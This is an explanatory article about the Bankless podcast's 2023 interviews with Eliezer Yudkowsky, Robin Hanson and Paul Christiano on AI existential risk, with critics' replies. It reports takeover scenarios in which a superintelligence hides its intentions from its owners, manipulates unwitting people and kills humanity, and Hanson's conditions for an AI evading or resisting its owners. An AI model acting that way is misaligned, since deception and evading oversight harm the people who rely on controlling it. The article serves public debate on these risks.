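# Ryan Sean Adams and the Bankless podcast's interviews on AI existential risk

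## Ryan Sean Adams, Bankless and the show's turn to AI

Ryan Sean Adams is a cryptocurrency investor and a co-founder of Bankless, a newsletter and podcast about digital money that he has hosted with David Hoffman. On 20 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they published an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent two decades on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky told them that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Few people outside a small circle of researchers and online followers had heard that argument at length, and the episode brought it to an audience of crypto investors. A saved copy of its YouTube page (Bankless, 2023) shows 294,537 views. Adams and Hoffman then invited people who disagreed with Yudkowsky, starting with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The interviews therefore let an outsider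 hear several quite different positions on AI risk, each explained to the same two non-specialists.

### Adams, Hoffman and "going bankless"

Adams worked as a consultant in health-care technology before he moved to crypto, according to *Founder of Mythos Capital, Host of Bankless*, a profile on the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap. He then founded Mythos Capital, a crypto investment firm. TokenRadar's *Ryan Sean Adams* dates the founding to 2017, but TokenRadar is an aggregator, so the year is less certain. Epicenter's *Mythos Capital*, the notes to Adams's interview on that crypto podcast, describes the firm as a fund that also offered staking to large holders. On some blockchains, owners can earn payments by staking, which means locking up coins as a deposit and helping to check transactions. Mythos did this work for its clients.

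Bankless began as Adams's newsletter. To "go bankless" is to save, borrow, lend and trade without a bank, using cryptocurrency that one controls directly. Adams presented this as a matter of personal sovereignty and gave his readers practical steps. Most of those steps used Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can alter it. Bitcoin's ledger mainly records payments, but Ethereum's also runs programs, which developers have used to build lending markets and exchanges that work without a bank or broker. These services are known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. Ethereum's own currency is ether (ETH).

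According to CoinMarketCap's *David Hoffman*, Hoffman had been chief operating officer of RealT, a company that sells shares in houses as blockchain tokens, and had co-hosted a podcast of debates between supporters of Bitcoin and of Ethereum. He became co-owner of Bankless and wrote many of its announcements. Blockworks' *David Hoffman*, a speaker biography, states that he holds 99% of his wealth outside banks and inside Ethereum. Blockworks' *Ryan Sean Adams* describes Adams's mission as helping to bring the first billion people to crypto.

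The company grew to a team of about 20. The hosts were also raising money in the same weeks that they took up AI. On 2 March 2023, ten days after the Yudkowsky episode, CoinDesk's *Hosts of Bankless Podcast Raising $35M Crypto Venture Fund* (2023) reported that Adams and Hoffman would be general partners in a fund for very young crypto companies, with the investor Ben Lakoff. The three also made up its investment committee. The fund, Bankless Ventures, launched in April, the month of the Hanson and Christiano interviews. Hoffman announced a second fund about 21 months later in *We're Opening Bankless Ventures Fund II*.

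After six years of working with Hoffman, Adams has since announced that the first phase of Bankless was over and that he would move to a supporting role. ChainCatcher published the statement in *Bankless is rumored to have large-scale layoffs*. The layoff rumor in that headline is based on a post by one X user.

### Three terms from the first interview

Adams had planned to start with ChatGPT and work up to the larger worry. He soon asked Yudkowsky what "AGI" and "superintelligence" would look like, treating them as roughly the same thing. Yudkowsky answered that they are "pretty distinct concepts". His explanations, in the *Full Transcript* of the episode, are a good introduction to the vocabulary that later guests assumed listeners knew.

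Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person. "General" refers to this breadth and to how little retraining a system needs to do something new. Yudkowsky's example was that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at a beehive and imagine a dam in the shape of a honeycomb. Generality comes in degrees, and he said that if humans were fully general, they would be as good at writing code as they are at throwing and running. He judged the ChatGPT of February 2023 to be less general than a human, and thought it was unclear whether it was more or less general than a chimpanzee.

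A superintelligence is an AI better than all of humanity together at every mental task. The nearest existing example, in a very narrow field, is a chess program such as Stockfish. Its moves may not be perfect, but no unaided human can find better ones. Yudkowsky called this a kind of efficiency, a term he borrowed from economics. An ordinary investor cannot beat the market's estimate of Microsoft's share price a week from now, because the price already reflects everything that the investor knows. When Yudkowsky wondered whether the audience would follow, Adams told him, "We're all crypto investors here." Humanity would be just as unable to improve on a superintelligence's answer to any question or its choice of any action.

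Adams took this to mean a machine that knows all the moves in advance. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying it would have good probabilities and good replies ready for whatever people might try. The chess comparison also shows that an observer can predict the outcome without being able to predict the moves. Anyone who could always name Stockfish's next move would play as well as Stockfish, but a beginner can predict with great confidence that it will win, because they know what it is steering towards.

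Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, including in situations it was not trained on. Hoffman introduced it as a question of giving machines human morality and ethics, but Yudkowsky thought the difficulty began well before morality. His test case was an order to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cellular level, without destroying the world as a side effect. He chose a task nobody can do today, so the AI would have to be smart enough to invent new technology, and researchers could not make the problem easier by limiting its intelligence. He also chose a task that poses no moral puzzle. Yudkowsky held that in 2023 researchers could not get a powerful AI to carry out even this order safely, so they had no reason to expect success with "be good".

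### Why a crypto show took up the subject

According to Adams, the show's turn to AI began when the hosts wanted to do an episode on the subject and "accidentally waded into the deep end of the pool". Two months later, Hoffman and his colleagues conceded in the newsletter that AI might seem out of scope for a publication about crypto, but said it would touch everything. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman argued that nobody would enjoy the future of crypto unless humanity survived to see it.

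He also already had a way to think about the problem. He wrote that Bankless had talked about "coordination and moloch" since it began. Moloch is the hosts' name for a coordination failure, in which each party's incentives lead to a result that all of them dislike. For example, fishing crews may each take a little too much because others will take whatever they leave, until no fish remain. The name comes from a god in the Hebrew Bible who demanded child sacrifice, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave it its modern use in a 2014 essay, *Meditations on Moloch*. It caught on among Ethereum's supporters because a blockchain is an attempt to overcome such failures on a small scale. It gets strangers who do not trust one another to keep a single honest record by paying those who follow the rules and, on Ethereum, fining those who break them.

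Hoffman called alignment perhaps the largest trap of this kind that people now alive will face. A race between AI companies does fit the description, because each might prefer to go slowly, but a company that slows down alone hands the lead to a rival. But "it's all coordination", as Hoffman put it, leaves out the technical half of what Yudkowsky had told the hosts. According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows how to align a very powerful AI, so even companies in perfect agreement would still lack a method, though agreement would give them time to look for one.

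Hoffman's post was a call to action, and it misstated at least one fact. He wrote that the physicist Max Tegmark had called for a six-month pause on all AI development. In an open letter published in March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

In May 2025, Hoffman (2025) announced in *Bankless Is Changing* that AI and other frontier technology would move to a separate feed, the Limitless podcast, while Bankless refocused on Ethereum.

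### How Bankless made and sold an AI episode

The hosts prepared a written agenda for every interview. Yudkowsky's had four parts: whether ChatGPT marked a new era, what a superintelligence could do, why it would probably end humanity, and whether anyone could prevent that. The interview touched on all four, but the hosts abandoned the agenda near its end because, Hoffman said, there seemed no point in continuing with it once they had reached the crux of the conversation.

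Adams and Hoffman recorded the episode's introduction after the guest had left. In it Adams, who was badly shaken, warned people unready for an existential crisis to skip the episode. Listeners also learned that the guest expected humanity's destruction, and that Adams had found this hard to bear, some minutes before they heard any argument for it. The introduction was honest in one way, since Adams admitted that he lacked the knowledge to dispute what he had heard and that he and Hoffman could have done a better job as interviewers. It was also strong advertising. In the episode notes for Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the warning became "Once you dive in, there's no going back."

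The same notes link to the show's sponsors, all of them crypto businesses or projects: the exchange Kraken, the trading service Uniswap, the Ethereum add-on network Arbitrum, and the makers of Phantom and MetaMask, which are software wallets for holding and spending cryptocurrency. Bankless also discloses in the notes that its writers own crypto assets.

The hosts then recorded a debrief, a separate discussion of the interview just after it ended. Bankless normally kept debriefs for its paying subscribers, whom it calls Citizens, but it released the half-hour one on Yudkowsky to everyone. In the notes to *DEBRIEF* (2023), Bankless explained that "the fate of humanity might depend on it" and invited readers to subscribe to get a debrief every Monday. Citizens also heard some interviews early. In his post about Christiano, Hoffman told readers "This is not a drill", urged them to spread the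 word, and explained that Citizens could listen later that day and everybody else on Monday. He assured non-subscribers that Bankless was not hoarding the information. The delay of a few days did no harm, but it shows how closely the alarm and the subscription business were linked.

Bankless also sold each of these conversations as a collectible non-fungible token (NFT), an entry on the Ethereum blockchain that records who owns a particular digital item, in this case a piece of artwork. There were 100 tokens for Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* (2023). The artwork came from 19 seconds of the interview in which Yudkowsky explains that the first powerful AI will be bad because nobody knows how to make a good one, so the danger is not one bad AI among twenty good ones. Bankless promised 10% of the proceeds to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In the follow-up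 session with listeners, a speaker identified as 0xLucas in corrections to the *Transcript* told the audience about the limited edition and where to find it.

The Christiano token of April 2023 was a smaller edition of 24. Its artwork drew on his remark that people will probably have deployed AI nearly everywhere before it could kill them. The first token had raised money for the guest's cause, but this time Bankless (2023) promised the 10% to Bankless DAO, a community that had grown out of the show. Christiano's own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had no share. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that holds money in common on a blockchain and usually decides how to spend it by a vote of its token holders. According to Blockworks' *Bankless Enhances Web3 Push With New 2.0 Launch*, the founders of Bankless had started the DAO in May 2021 and given part of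 its token, BANK, to their premium subscribers. By the spring of 2023 its treasury held about $1.4 million, mostly in BANK and ether.

None of this gives much reason to suspect that financial interests influenced the choice of guests or the questions. In *Why We're Launching Bankless Ventures*, Bankless stated that it takes no payment for interviews, labels its adverts, and gives the fund's portfolio companies no special access. Those rules matter most when a guest has a token to promote, and Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano did not come on the show to promote one. A likelier influence is the need to attract an audience, which any such show has, because frightening episodes with frightening titles draw listeners. The sequel with Hanson had an equally blunt but reassuring title.

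### The main AI episodes

- 20 February 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *We're All Gonna Die*
- 17 April 2023: Robin Hanson, in Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023)
- 24 April 2023: Paul Christiano, on the alignment problem
- 11 December 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum
- 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, in Limitless' *AI DEBATE*
- 2025: Jeremie and Edouard Harris, *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence*, from the episode list in Limitless' *Ryan Sean Adams*
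- 29 July 2025: Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed on Bankless
- 2026: Christian Catalini, interviewed on Bankless about his paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*

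## February 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky's interview and the listeners' questions

Adams began by asking whether ChatGPT was something to worry about. Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero. In the *Full Transcript*, he explained that users kept finding prompts that got better work out of it, but each discovery improved it only a little, and taking over the world would need a very large improvement. He was more worried about the money that ChatGPT was attracting. Most of it would achieve nothing, as in any field, but 1% of $10 billion could still pay for a real advance. He hoped for a ten-year "AI winter", a long stall in progress, but he did not expect one, and none came.

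### Why Yudkowsky expected everyone to die

Yudkowsky's case against later systems builds on the comparison with Stockfish, whose victory is easier to predict than its moves. He argued that if a superintelligence has a goal that doesn't involve people, some other use of the world's matter, including the matter in people and their farms, will serve that goal better than leaving everyone alive. Expecting humanity to survive is therefore, in his view, like expecting Stockfish to blunder. When Adams asked why the AI would hate us, Yudkowsky replied that it would feel neither hatred nor love, but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

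The chess comparison supports only part of this. Stockfish's goal is known because programmers chose it. To predict that everyone dies, Yudkowsky also needs a reason to think a superintelligence's goal will leave people out, and his main reason comes from evolution.

Yudkowsky said that natural selection optimized our ancestors only for leaving more copies of their genes. Our ancestors had no idea what a gene was, but they had appetites, such as those for sex and for sweet or fatty food, that led to more offspring in the conditions where those appetites evolved. Conditions then changed, and people with the same appetites now use condoms and eat ice cream. If natural selection had been an engineer with foresight, he said, men would be fighting for the right to donate to sperm banks. He expected something similar or worse from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, in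 which a computer repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers so that the network scores a little better. Developers can use it to get the behaviour they want in the situations they train on, but they cannot use it to choose what the system will care about.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that the comparison with evolution reveals roughly nothing about how hard alignment is. Pope is an alignment researcher who at the time put the chance of doom at about 5%. He argues that natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's way of learning, while a person's values form later, through experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, works directly on the part of the network that stores what it has learned. On this view, a person eating ice cream is like a new system trained in a city where eating ice cream was rewarding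 from the start, rather than one trained on gazelle meat and then released there. Pope's practical advice is that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, because developers often use reward rules that a computer has learned, and they do not know exactly what those rules favour.

This objection seems strong against using evolution as evidence, but Pope and Yudkowsky agree on more than their tone suggests. Like Yudkowsky, Pope thinks that training a system towards a target almost never makes it want that target. In his view, a language model predicts text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill without wanting to. They disagree about what the system will be like instead. Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner, and said that nobody knows how to pick out a kind one. Pope replied that the minds anyone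 could build soon fill only a thin sliver of that space, because few learning methods work well and developers train on much the same human text. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40. Results like this suggest that similar training produces similar networks, but they don't show that the networks have values like people's.

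Yudkowsky said researchers would solve alignment if they had 50 years and unlimited retries. The founders of AI had expected ten researchers to make substantial progress in two months, but the field took about 70 years to do what they had hoped for. Researchers normally learn how hard a problem is by failing at it, but Yudkowsky expected the first serious failure at alignment to kill everyone. In his scenario, a superintelligence would hide its intentions, use unwitting people to help it build self-replicating microscopic machines, and kill everyone at once.

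Yudkowsky granted that he must be wrong about something, but did not find this reassuring. He argued that an engineer who has made a mistake about a new rocket should not expect it to fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thought this comparison was backwards, because Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic who says the rocket will fail, and if the critic is mistaken, the rocket is more likely to work. Pope is right about that, but how much more likely depends on how many other things must go right, and he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about that as much as before.

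### How soon, and how suddenly

Near the end, Adams asked, "Okay, doc, how long do we have?" Yudkowsky said that nobody could know. He recalled that Enrico Fermi, two years before building the first nuclear reactor, had thought chain reactions might be 50 years away. Yudkowsky said it could take three years or 15, but he did not see it taking 50 unless some other catastrophe struck civilization first. These figures were not probabilities, and a reader who knew people at MIRI warned in the comments under the *Full Transcript* against treating them as such. That reader believed Yudkowsky gave AGI a better than even chance of arriving by 2038, but would not have believed a report that he put the chance above 90%.

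Yudkowsky was more definite about the order of events, predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed one million people. He therefore did not expect an earlier disaster large enough to serve as a warning. He doubted that the world would learn from one anyway, because he thought American health agencies had learned little from COVID.

His reason was speed. In the board game Go, programs went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year. About a year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game in days without studying any human games. These programs couldn't improve themselves, but an AI that was better than people at building AI could, and its gains would compound. Both sides of this debate call that jump foom.

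Pope objected that Go is an unusually easy case. It has exact rules for who has won, so a computer can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but nobody can generate a million scientific discoveries and score them automatically. He added that a computer could probably learn to sort lists better than any human in about a second, and no one would take that as a sign of sudden general intelligence. Performance on single tasks often jumps, while ability across many tasks had risen quickly but smoothly. Pope's objection is a good reason not to rely on Go, but it doesn't settle what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the part of the argument that mattered most to Yudkowsky.

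### How Adams and Hoffman took it

In the introduction, Adams said he appreciated Yudkowsky's honesty the way a patient might appreciate the honesty of a doctor who has just told them their illness is terminal. During the interview, he asked some questions that he thought many listeners would share, on behalf of "the 10-year-old in me".

One of these was why everyone building AI could not simply agree to be very careful, since the world had so far avoided nuclear war. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine that people could make nuclear weapons from laundry detergent. Bigger piles of detergent would produce more gold, until one was big enough to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could calculate how big was too big, and the people making the gold would not want to hear about the danger. In the later session, he explained that nobody profits from starting a nuclear war and everyone knows how it would end,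 whereas each step in building AI is profitable until the last one. His answer to this very simple question is probably the clearest explanation in the interview of why he thought coordination would fail.

Adams was less effective when Yudkowsky did not answer a question. He asked whether Yudkowsky's view was the consensus, and whether he could put his opponents' arguments in their best form. Yudkowsky said it was not. He then described prominent critics as people who mocked the idea without engaging with it, and better-informed ones as blind optimists who had not yet met the real difficulties. He did not give their arguments, and neither host asked again. Adams found another way to hear those arguments when he said that a patient with such a diagnosis would consult other doctors, and asked whom Bankless should talk to. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as the main technical voice against him,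 and also suggested the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Kelsey Piper and Robin Hanson.

The hosts abandoned the part of their agenda about crypto, the metaverse and AI, though Adams did mention one of the planned questions. He asked whether people in crypto should worry that they were building property rights and programmable money that AIs could later use against us. Adams guessed that Yudkowsky would say yes but add that it made no difference, and Yudkowsky never took up the question. That was a missed opportunity, because it was the one subject the hosts knew better than their guest, and the worry does not depend on superintelligence. A bank will ask who is opening an account, but any program with the right cryptographic key can spend cryptocurrency. Bankless returned to the subject of AIs as users of crypto in later years.

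Hoffman was much calmer. He said he usually reacted to such things with "Oh, whatever, okay" and got on with his life, and he jokingly offered to counsel Adams. When Adams read out the show's standard warning that crypto is risky and listeners could lose everything, Hoffman added, "Apparently not as risky as AI, though." But he had not found a flaw in the argument. Towards the end of the interview he said he had had nothing to say for a while, and in the later session he worried that further objections would feel like the bargaining stage of dying.

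Adams told Yudkowsky about one objection from the debrief, which Bankless released the day after the interview. Adams and Hoffman had wondered why an AI could not just fly off and leave Earth alone.

### The listeners' questions

Yudkowsky returned about a week later for a live audio session on Twitter Spaces, where the hosts relayed questions from their audience. A listener called stirs had asked why the AI would undoubtedly kill us, and Adams added the question from the debrief. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could colonize the universe slightly sooner if it used up the energy on Earth's surface as it left. He agreed that an AI that cared even slightly about people would spare them. But he thought slight care was as hard to produce as complete care, just as a computer that only occasionally runs Windows 11 still needs all of Windows 11.

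The software comparison is weak because nobody writes an AI's values line by line. Yudkowsky himself says that an optimizer leaves distorted fragments of its target in the mind it produces, and evolution did leave many people wanting children. Some concern for people might survive AI training in the same way. He could answer that distorted concern is little comfort. In the interview he guessed, very tentatively, that an AI trained to predict humans might come to like tiny imitation humans that are easier to predict. Still, if fragments do survive, the outcome depends on which ones.

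Adams then asked whether people might live alongside an AI as many animals live alongside us. Yudkowsky said that people keep cows because they cannot yet make meat from grass any other way, whereas a superintelligence could redesign the cow from scratch. That answer covers livestock, but Adams had mostly meant animals that people ignore. To cover those, Yudkowsky has to rely on the claim that a superintelligence would want all the matter and energy within reach.

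Other listeners had dismissed the episode as "doomerism", the latest in a long line of predictions that the world was about to end. Yudkowsky answered with a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. Someone who knows only that people once predicted nuclear weapons would destroy the world, and that this didn't happen, has one trial and no disasters, which gives a 1/3 chance of disaster. Adding more failed predictions lowers that number but teaches nobody anything about AI. He said that to learn about AI, people have to study how the technology works instead of psychoanalysing those who warn about it.

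He was right, but he did not always follow the advice himself. In the interview he had attributed disagreement among researchers to their inexperience, saying that they were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics". Pope found this patronizing and pointed out that experienced theorists had once given seemingly excellent reasons why today's large neural networks could not work.

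Hoffman relayed a more hopeful idea from the Bankless chat server: AI learns from human data, which carries human values, so perhaps the AI will have those values too. Yudkowsky saw "a distant glimmer of hope" in this, because a system that predicts people well must understand something about what they value. But a system can understand a value without acting on it, and he knew of no way to find that knowledge inside the system and make the system plan according to it.

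Pope was more optimistic about the data, arguing that developers can instil a behaviour more easily when they have many examples of it. They have many examples of people acting on human values and roughly none of people duplicating a strawberry, so Yudkowsky's test case may be harder than ordinary decency. If so, failing the strawberry test would be weak evidence about whether an AI can be good. But a system that behaves well on familiar tasks may not do so on unfamiliar ones. Pope noted that ChatGPT stayed within OpenAI's rules in most ordinary conversations and quickly broke them for a clever user. He blamed the user, not the model, and thought an AI could learn to avoid situations that would corrupt it, as people do.

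Adams asked whether a nearly superintelligent AI could tell us how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that wanted to give a true answer would already be aligned, so the question assumes the solution. He would rather use a powerful AI for a narrow engineering task, because people can check a claim about the strength of sapphire much more easily than a claim about alignment. His argument works well against trusting a superintelligence, but less well against the somewhat weaker system Adams described, which might do useful research before it could fool everyone who checked it. Whether people can check such research well enough is the problem of scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves.

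### Readers, critics and the microscopic machines

Volunteers transcribed both conversations, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected the text. The corrected version appeared in March on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, and on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good. The *Full Transcript* was listed with 83 points from LessWrong users and 54 from EA Forum users. An April post that defended neural networks, and took its title from Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", had 213. One commenter agreed that alignment was hard but complained that Yudkowsky kept going off on tangents only insiders could follow, and asked for a version that people in the AI industry could digest.

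A listener called Luke had asked how the AI in the takeover scenario could use anybody's atoms without a body. Hoffman pressed the point, saying that the argument depended on technology that did not exist. Yudkowsky answered that it depended only on the AI being clever enough to invent the technology. In the interview he had called the microscopic machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) traced this phrase to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and found no scientific use of it.

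From the early 2000s, a small group of researchers pursued a related idea. They hoped to build diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time and to have working factories by 2030. According to titotal, all of the group's listed publications were theoretical or computational. Its one experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, partly because the surface was so hard to image that the team couldn't tell whether an attempt had worked. The team then moved to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch. At the current pace, titotal guessed, the technology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. An advanced AI would speed things up but would still have to wait for simulations, parts and samples.

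Commenters replied that this mostly measured how slowly humans work, and titotal had set aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had also said in the interview that this was a plan he could think of, and that something smarter might find a better one. So the criticism does not refute the general claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it should probably lower a reader's confidence somewhat. One commenter compared the situation to a man who keeps saying that a ship's boilers will explode, then switches to sandbanks once an expert has cleared the boilers. His listeners should notice the switch, even though he may be right that the ship will sink.

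### From "no political solution" to "shut it all down"

In February, Yudkowsky told Bankless that any hope lay in a technical solution, and that people hoping for a political one had not understood the technical problem. He said they imagined stopping a few bad actors, when the danger was that anyone could destroy the world with AI and would still be able to year after year. To show how far away an adequate treaty was, he asked how the United States and China would ever agree to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of AI chips.

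On 29 March 2023, just over five weeks after the episode, TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In it he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. This proposal was close to what he had given Bankless as an example of the politically impossible.

Yudkowsky's view of the problem had hardly changed, but he was now willing to ask governments to shut down the large chip clusters. That had been his first answer in the interview when Hoffman asked what he would do with "God mode" for the 2020s. He wrote that people outside the field, hearing of the danger for the first time, were sensibly saying "maybe we should not", and that they deserved to know what stopping would take. He still thought such a demand could succeed only if policymakers realized that their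 own children would die otherwise.

By September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international ban had become the main remedy. They kept the argument about evolution, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with that title should be full of evidence but was not. They have an obvious interest in the matter, since they run an AI company and, as they note at the start of their essay, critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

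Yudkowsky had told the Twitter audience that his view was falsifiable, although "if it fails to be falsified, then everyone is dead". A theory whose main test comes at the end can still make earlier predictions that could turn out wrong, but the interview contains few besides his forecast about the first million deaths.

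## April 2023: Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano answer

Yudkowsky had named Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano as people who disagreed with him, and Bankless released its interviews with them a week apart. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought Yudkowsky's scenario required too many unlikely events. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, thought the danger was serious but well short of certain, and that researchers had some ways to reduce it.

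Adams told Hanson that the first interview had left him with "existential dread" and that Yudkowsky had basically told people to spend time with their loved ones. The published transcript has no such line, so Adams was probably remembering the mood of the conversation. Hanson had not heard the episode, but he had been debating the subject with Yudkowsky since 2008.

### What foom requires

The hosts had to ask Hanson what "foom" meant. In the transcript of the Bankless episode, he took Yudkowsky's story of a runaway AI apart into the things that would have to happen:

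- Someone gives an AI the task of improving itself.
- It finds one huge improvement, which helps with nearly every task and keeps working over perhaps ten orders of magnitude.
- Its owners do not notice until it can hide from them or resist them.
- It changes from a tool for a particular job into an agent with plans of its own.
- Its goals, presumably friendly at first, become radically different.
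- It has no rivals that can stop it and no conflicts among its own parts.

Hanson thought most of these would be unusual. Technology mostly improves through many small discoveries, each of which helps with a few tasks and then stops yielding gains. The AI would also start out no stronger than thousands of others, so owners who noticed a problem early could use those others against it. Most companies want AI for narrow jobs, and a system that plans car journeys is unlikely to start planning for its own survival. Anyone who built a more general agent would know what they had built and watch it accordingly.

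He did not assign probabilities to any of this. As an illustration, each of the six could have a 50% chance of being true and be independent, meaning that whether one is true does not affect the probability of the others. The chance of all six being true would then be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, which would be a poor basis for Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

But the six conditions are linked. Hanson himself said the main reason to imagine a fast improvement is that speed would explain why the owners miss it. A big enough improvement would also leave rivals behind. If the first condition has a 50% chance, and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is about 30%. Neither figure is an estimate of the real risk, and both cover only one route to disaster. Dividing almost any event into enough steps also makes it look improbable.

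One of the hosts offered the reply he thought Yudkowsky would give, "You're just describing intelligence", since evolution had already produced one species that came to dominate the rest and then pursued its own goals. Hanson answered that, in the long run, people should indeed expect descendants with very different agendas. He distinguished this from the claim that a particular computer system might explode in the next few years.

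This is a reasonable distinction, but it doesn't explain why the human example should count only for the long run. Hanson had already noted that believers in foom dismiss the last few centuries of technology as irrelevant, and accept only the rise of the human brain, and perhaps of life, as comparisons. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison is used, because one species did advance faster than all the others combined, while a single inventor almost never does.

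### Why nobody robs the retirees

In Hanson's default future, many AIs improve together and gradually take over the work, while people retire and live on their savings. The AIs could take those savings by force, but workers today could also kill retirees and take their belongings, and Hanson asked why they don't. The laws that protect retirees also protect workers from one another, and anyone who joined in the robbery would have to worry about being robbed next. AIs that needed property law to keep the peace among themselves would have the same reason to leave human savings alone. A single all-powerful AI would have no such reason, so Hanson thought its lack of rivals mattered more than its strange goals.

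The argument works only if the AIs keep humans inside the same legal system. European settlers in the Americas enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Workers also expect to retire one day, but an AI has no reason to expect to become human. Hanson did allow for a revolution, and he thought a war between humans and robots was far more likely than foom. But he expected political coalitions to shift, so some humans might side with some AIs against others.

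He also mentioned horses, which lost their work to cars without a war. Their numbers fell a long way before recovering, and most horses are now pets. Horses owned nothing, so property law could not help them, and a person without savings might be in a similar position.

Hanson did not promise that humanity would survive, although the episode's title said that we are not going to die. "I'm not trying to tell you nothing could go wrong," he told the hosts. He pointed out that people today have rejected many of their ancestors' deepest values, including their religions and clan loyalties, and he expected our descendants to reject many of ours. He thought those descendants would be almost entirely artificial within a thousand years. He then asked what would happen if a million years of such change took only a hundred years.

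One of the hosts objected that a child at least starts from its parents, while an AI inherits nothing. Hanson replied that companies build AIs to fit into jobs that people now do, and that large language models are already modelled on us. That makes them much closer to us than a random mind would be, but he set no limit on how far they might drift. Humans end up no longer in charge in both his scenario and Yudkowsky's, but Hanson said the two differ in speed, the number of AIs, how far the AIs' values move and whether they obey the law.

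### A pause, nuclear power and crypto

The hosts asked Hanson about the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. He would not support a pause even if governments could enforce it worldwide. Researchers would learn little in six months, he said, so the real purpose must be to give governments time to make the pause last. He said it would last, because people's basic fear is that AIs will be different from them and outcompete them, and no safety test can remove that fear.

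Hanson drew a comparison with nuclear power. Around 1970, he said, regulators began to let safety requirements rise until they used up any cost advantage, and nuclear power never became cheaper than the alternatives. He feared a world in which elites everywhere talk to one another, agree on what to forbid and slowly close off humanity's future. This concern comes partly from his work on aliens, which divides civilizations into "quiet" ones that stay at home and "grabby" ones that keep expanding. He wanted humanity to expand, and admitted that this would bring conflict, ugliness and descendants who seem alien to us.

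The nuclear comparison works best for a danger that people can survive and learn from. Someone who thinks the first serious failure will be the last has a good reason to accept the drawbacks of too much caution. But Hanson's practical objections do not depend on the comparison. The basic software was already public, smaller projects could continue under any limit on large ones, and a pause that other countries did not join would mainly cause the United States to lose its lead.

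The hosts got to crypto only in the last minute or so. Hanson said the industry had given most of its money and praise to people with a white paper and an algorithm, and too little to people who found customers and adapted the technology to their needs. He said crypto already had plenty of tools and platforms. This was fairly blunt advice, since several of the show's sponsors made tools and platforms.

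### How foom looks in 2026

Events have weakened two of Hanson's reasons for doubt. AI agents are now common because customers wanted systems that could carry out long tasks on their own, so no tool such as a route planner had to become an agent by accident. AI also writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, and these companies now plan to use AI to improve AI.

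METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported on the pace of AI progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length, measured mostly on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

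Hanson has so far been right that no single AI system would leap far ahead of the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete closely, and the best Chinese open models are some months behind. Progress has been much faster than the gradual change his examples suggested, but it has come from many improvements that several companies made at about the same time. Yudkowsky could reply that the leap comes once AI can do all of AI research without people, and METR's measurements cannot rule that out. They do show that strong rivals exist before any such leap, which Yudkowsky's scenario had given little attention.

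### Christiano's odds

Of the guests, Christiano had worked most directly on making AI systems safe. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. By 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center.

The hosts asked Christiano early on how likely AI was to kill everyone. He answered that "maybe there's a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover", with many or most humans dead (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). He also said the overall figure might be "more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level.

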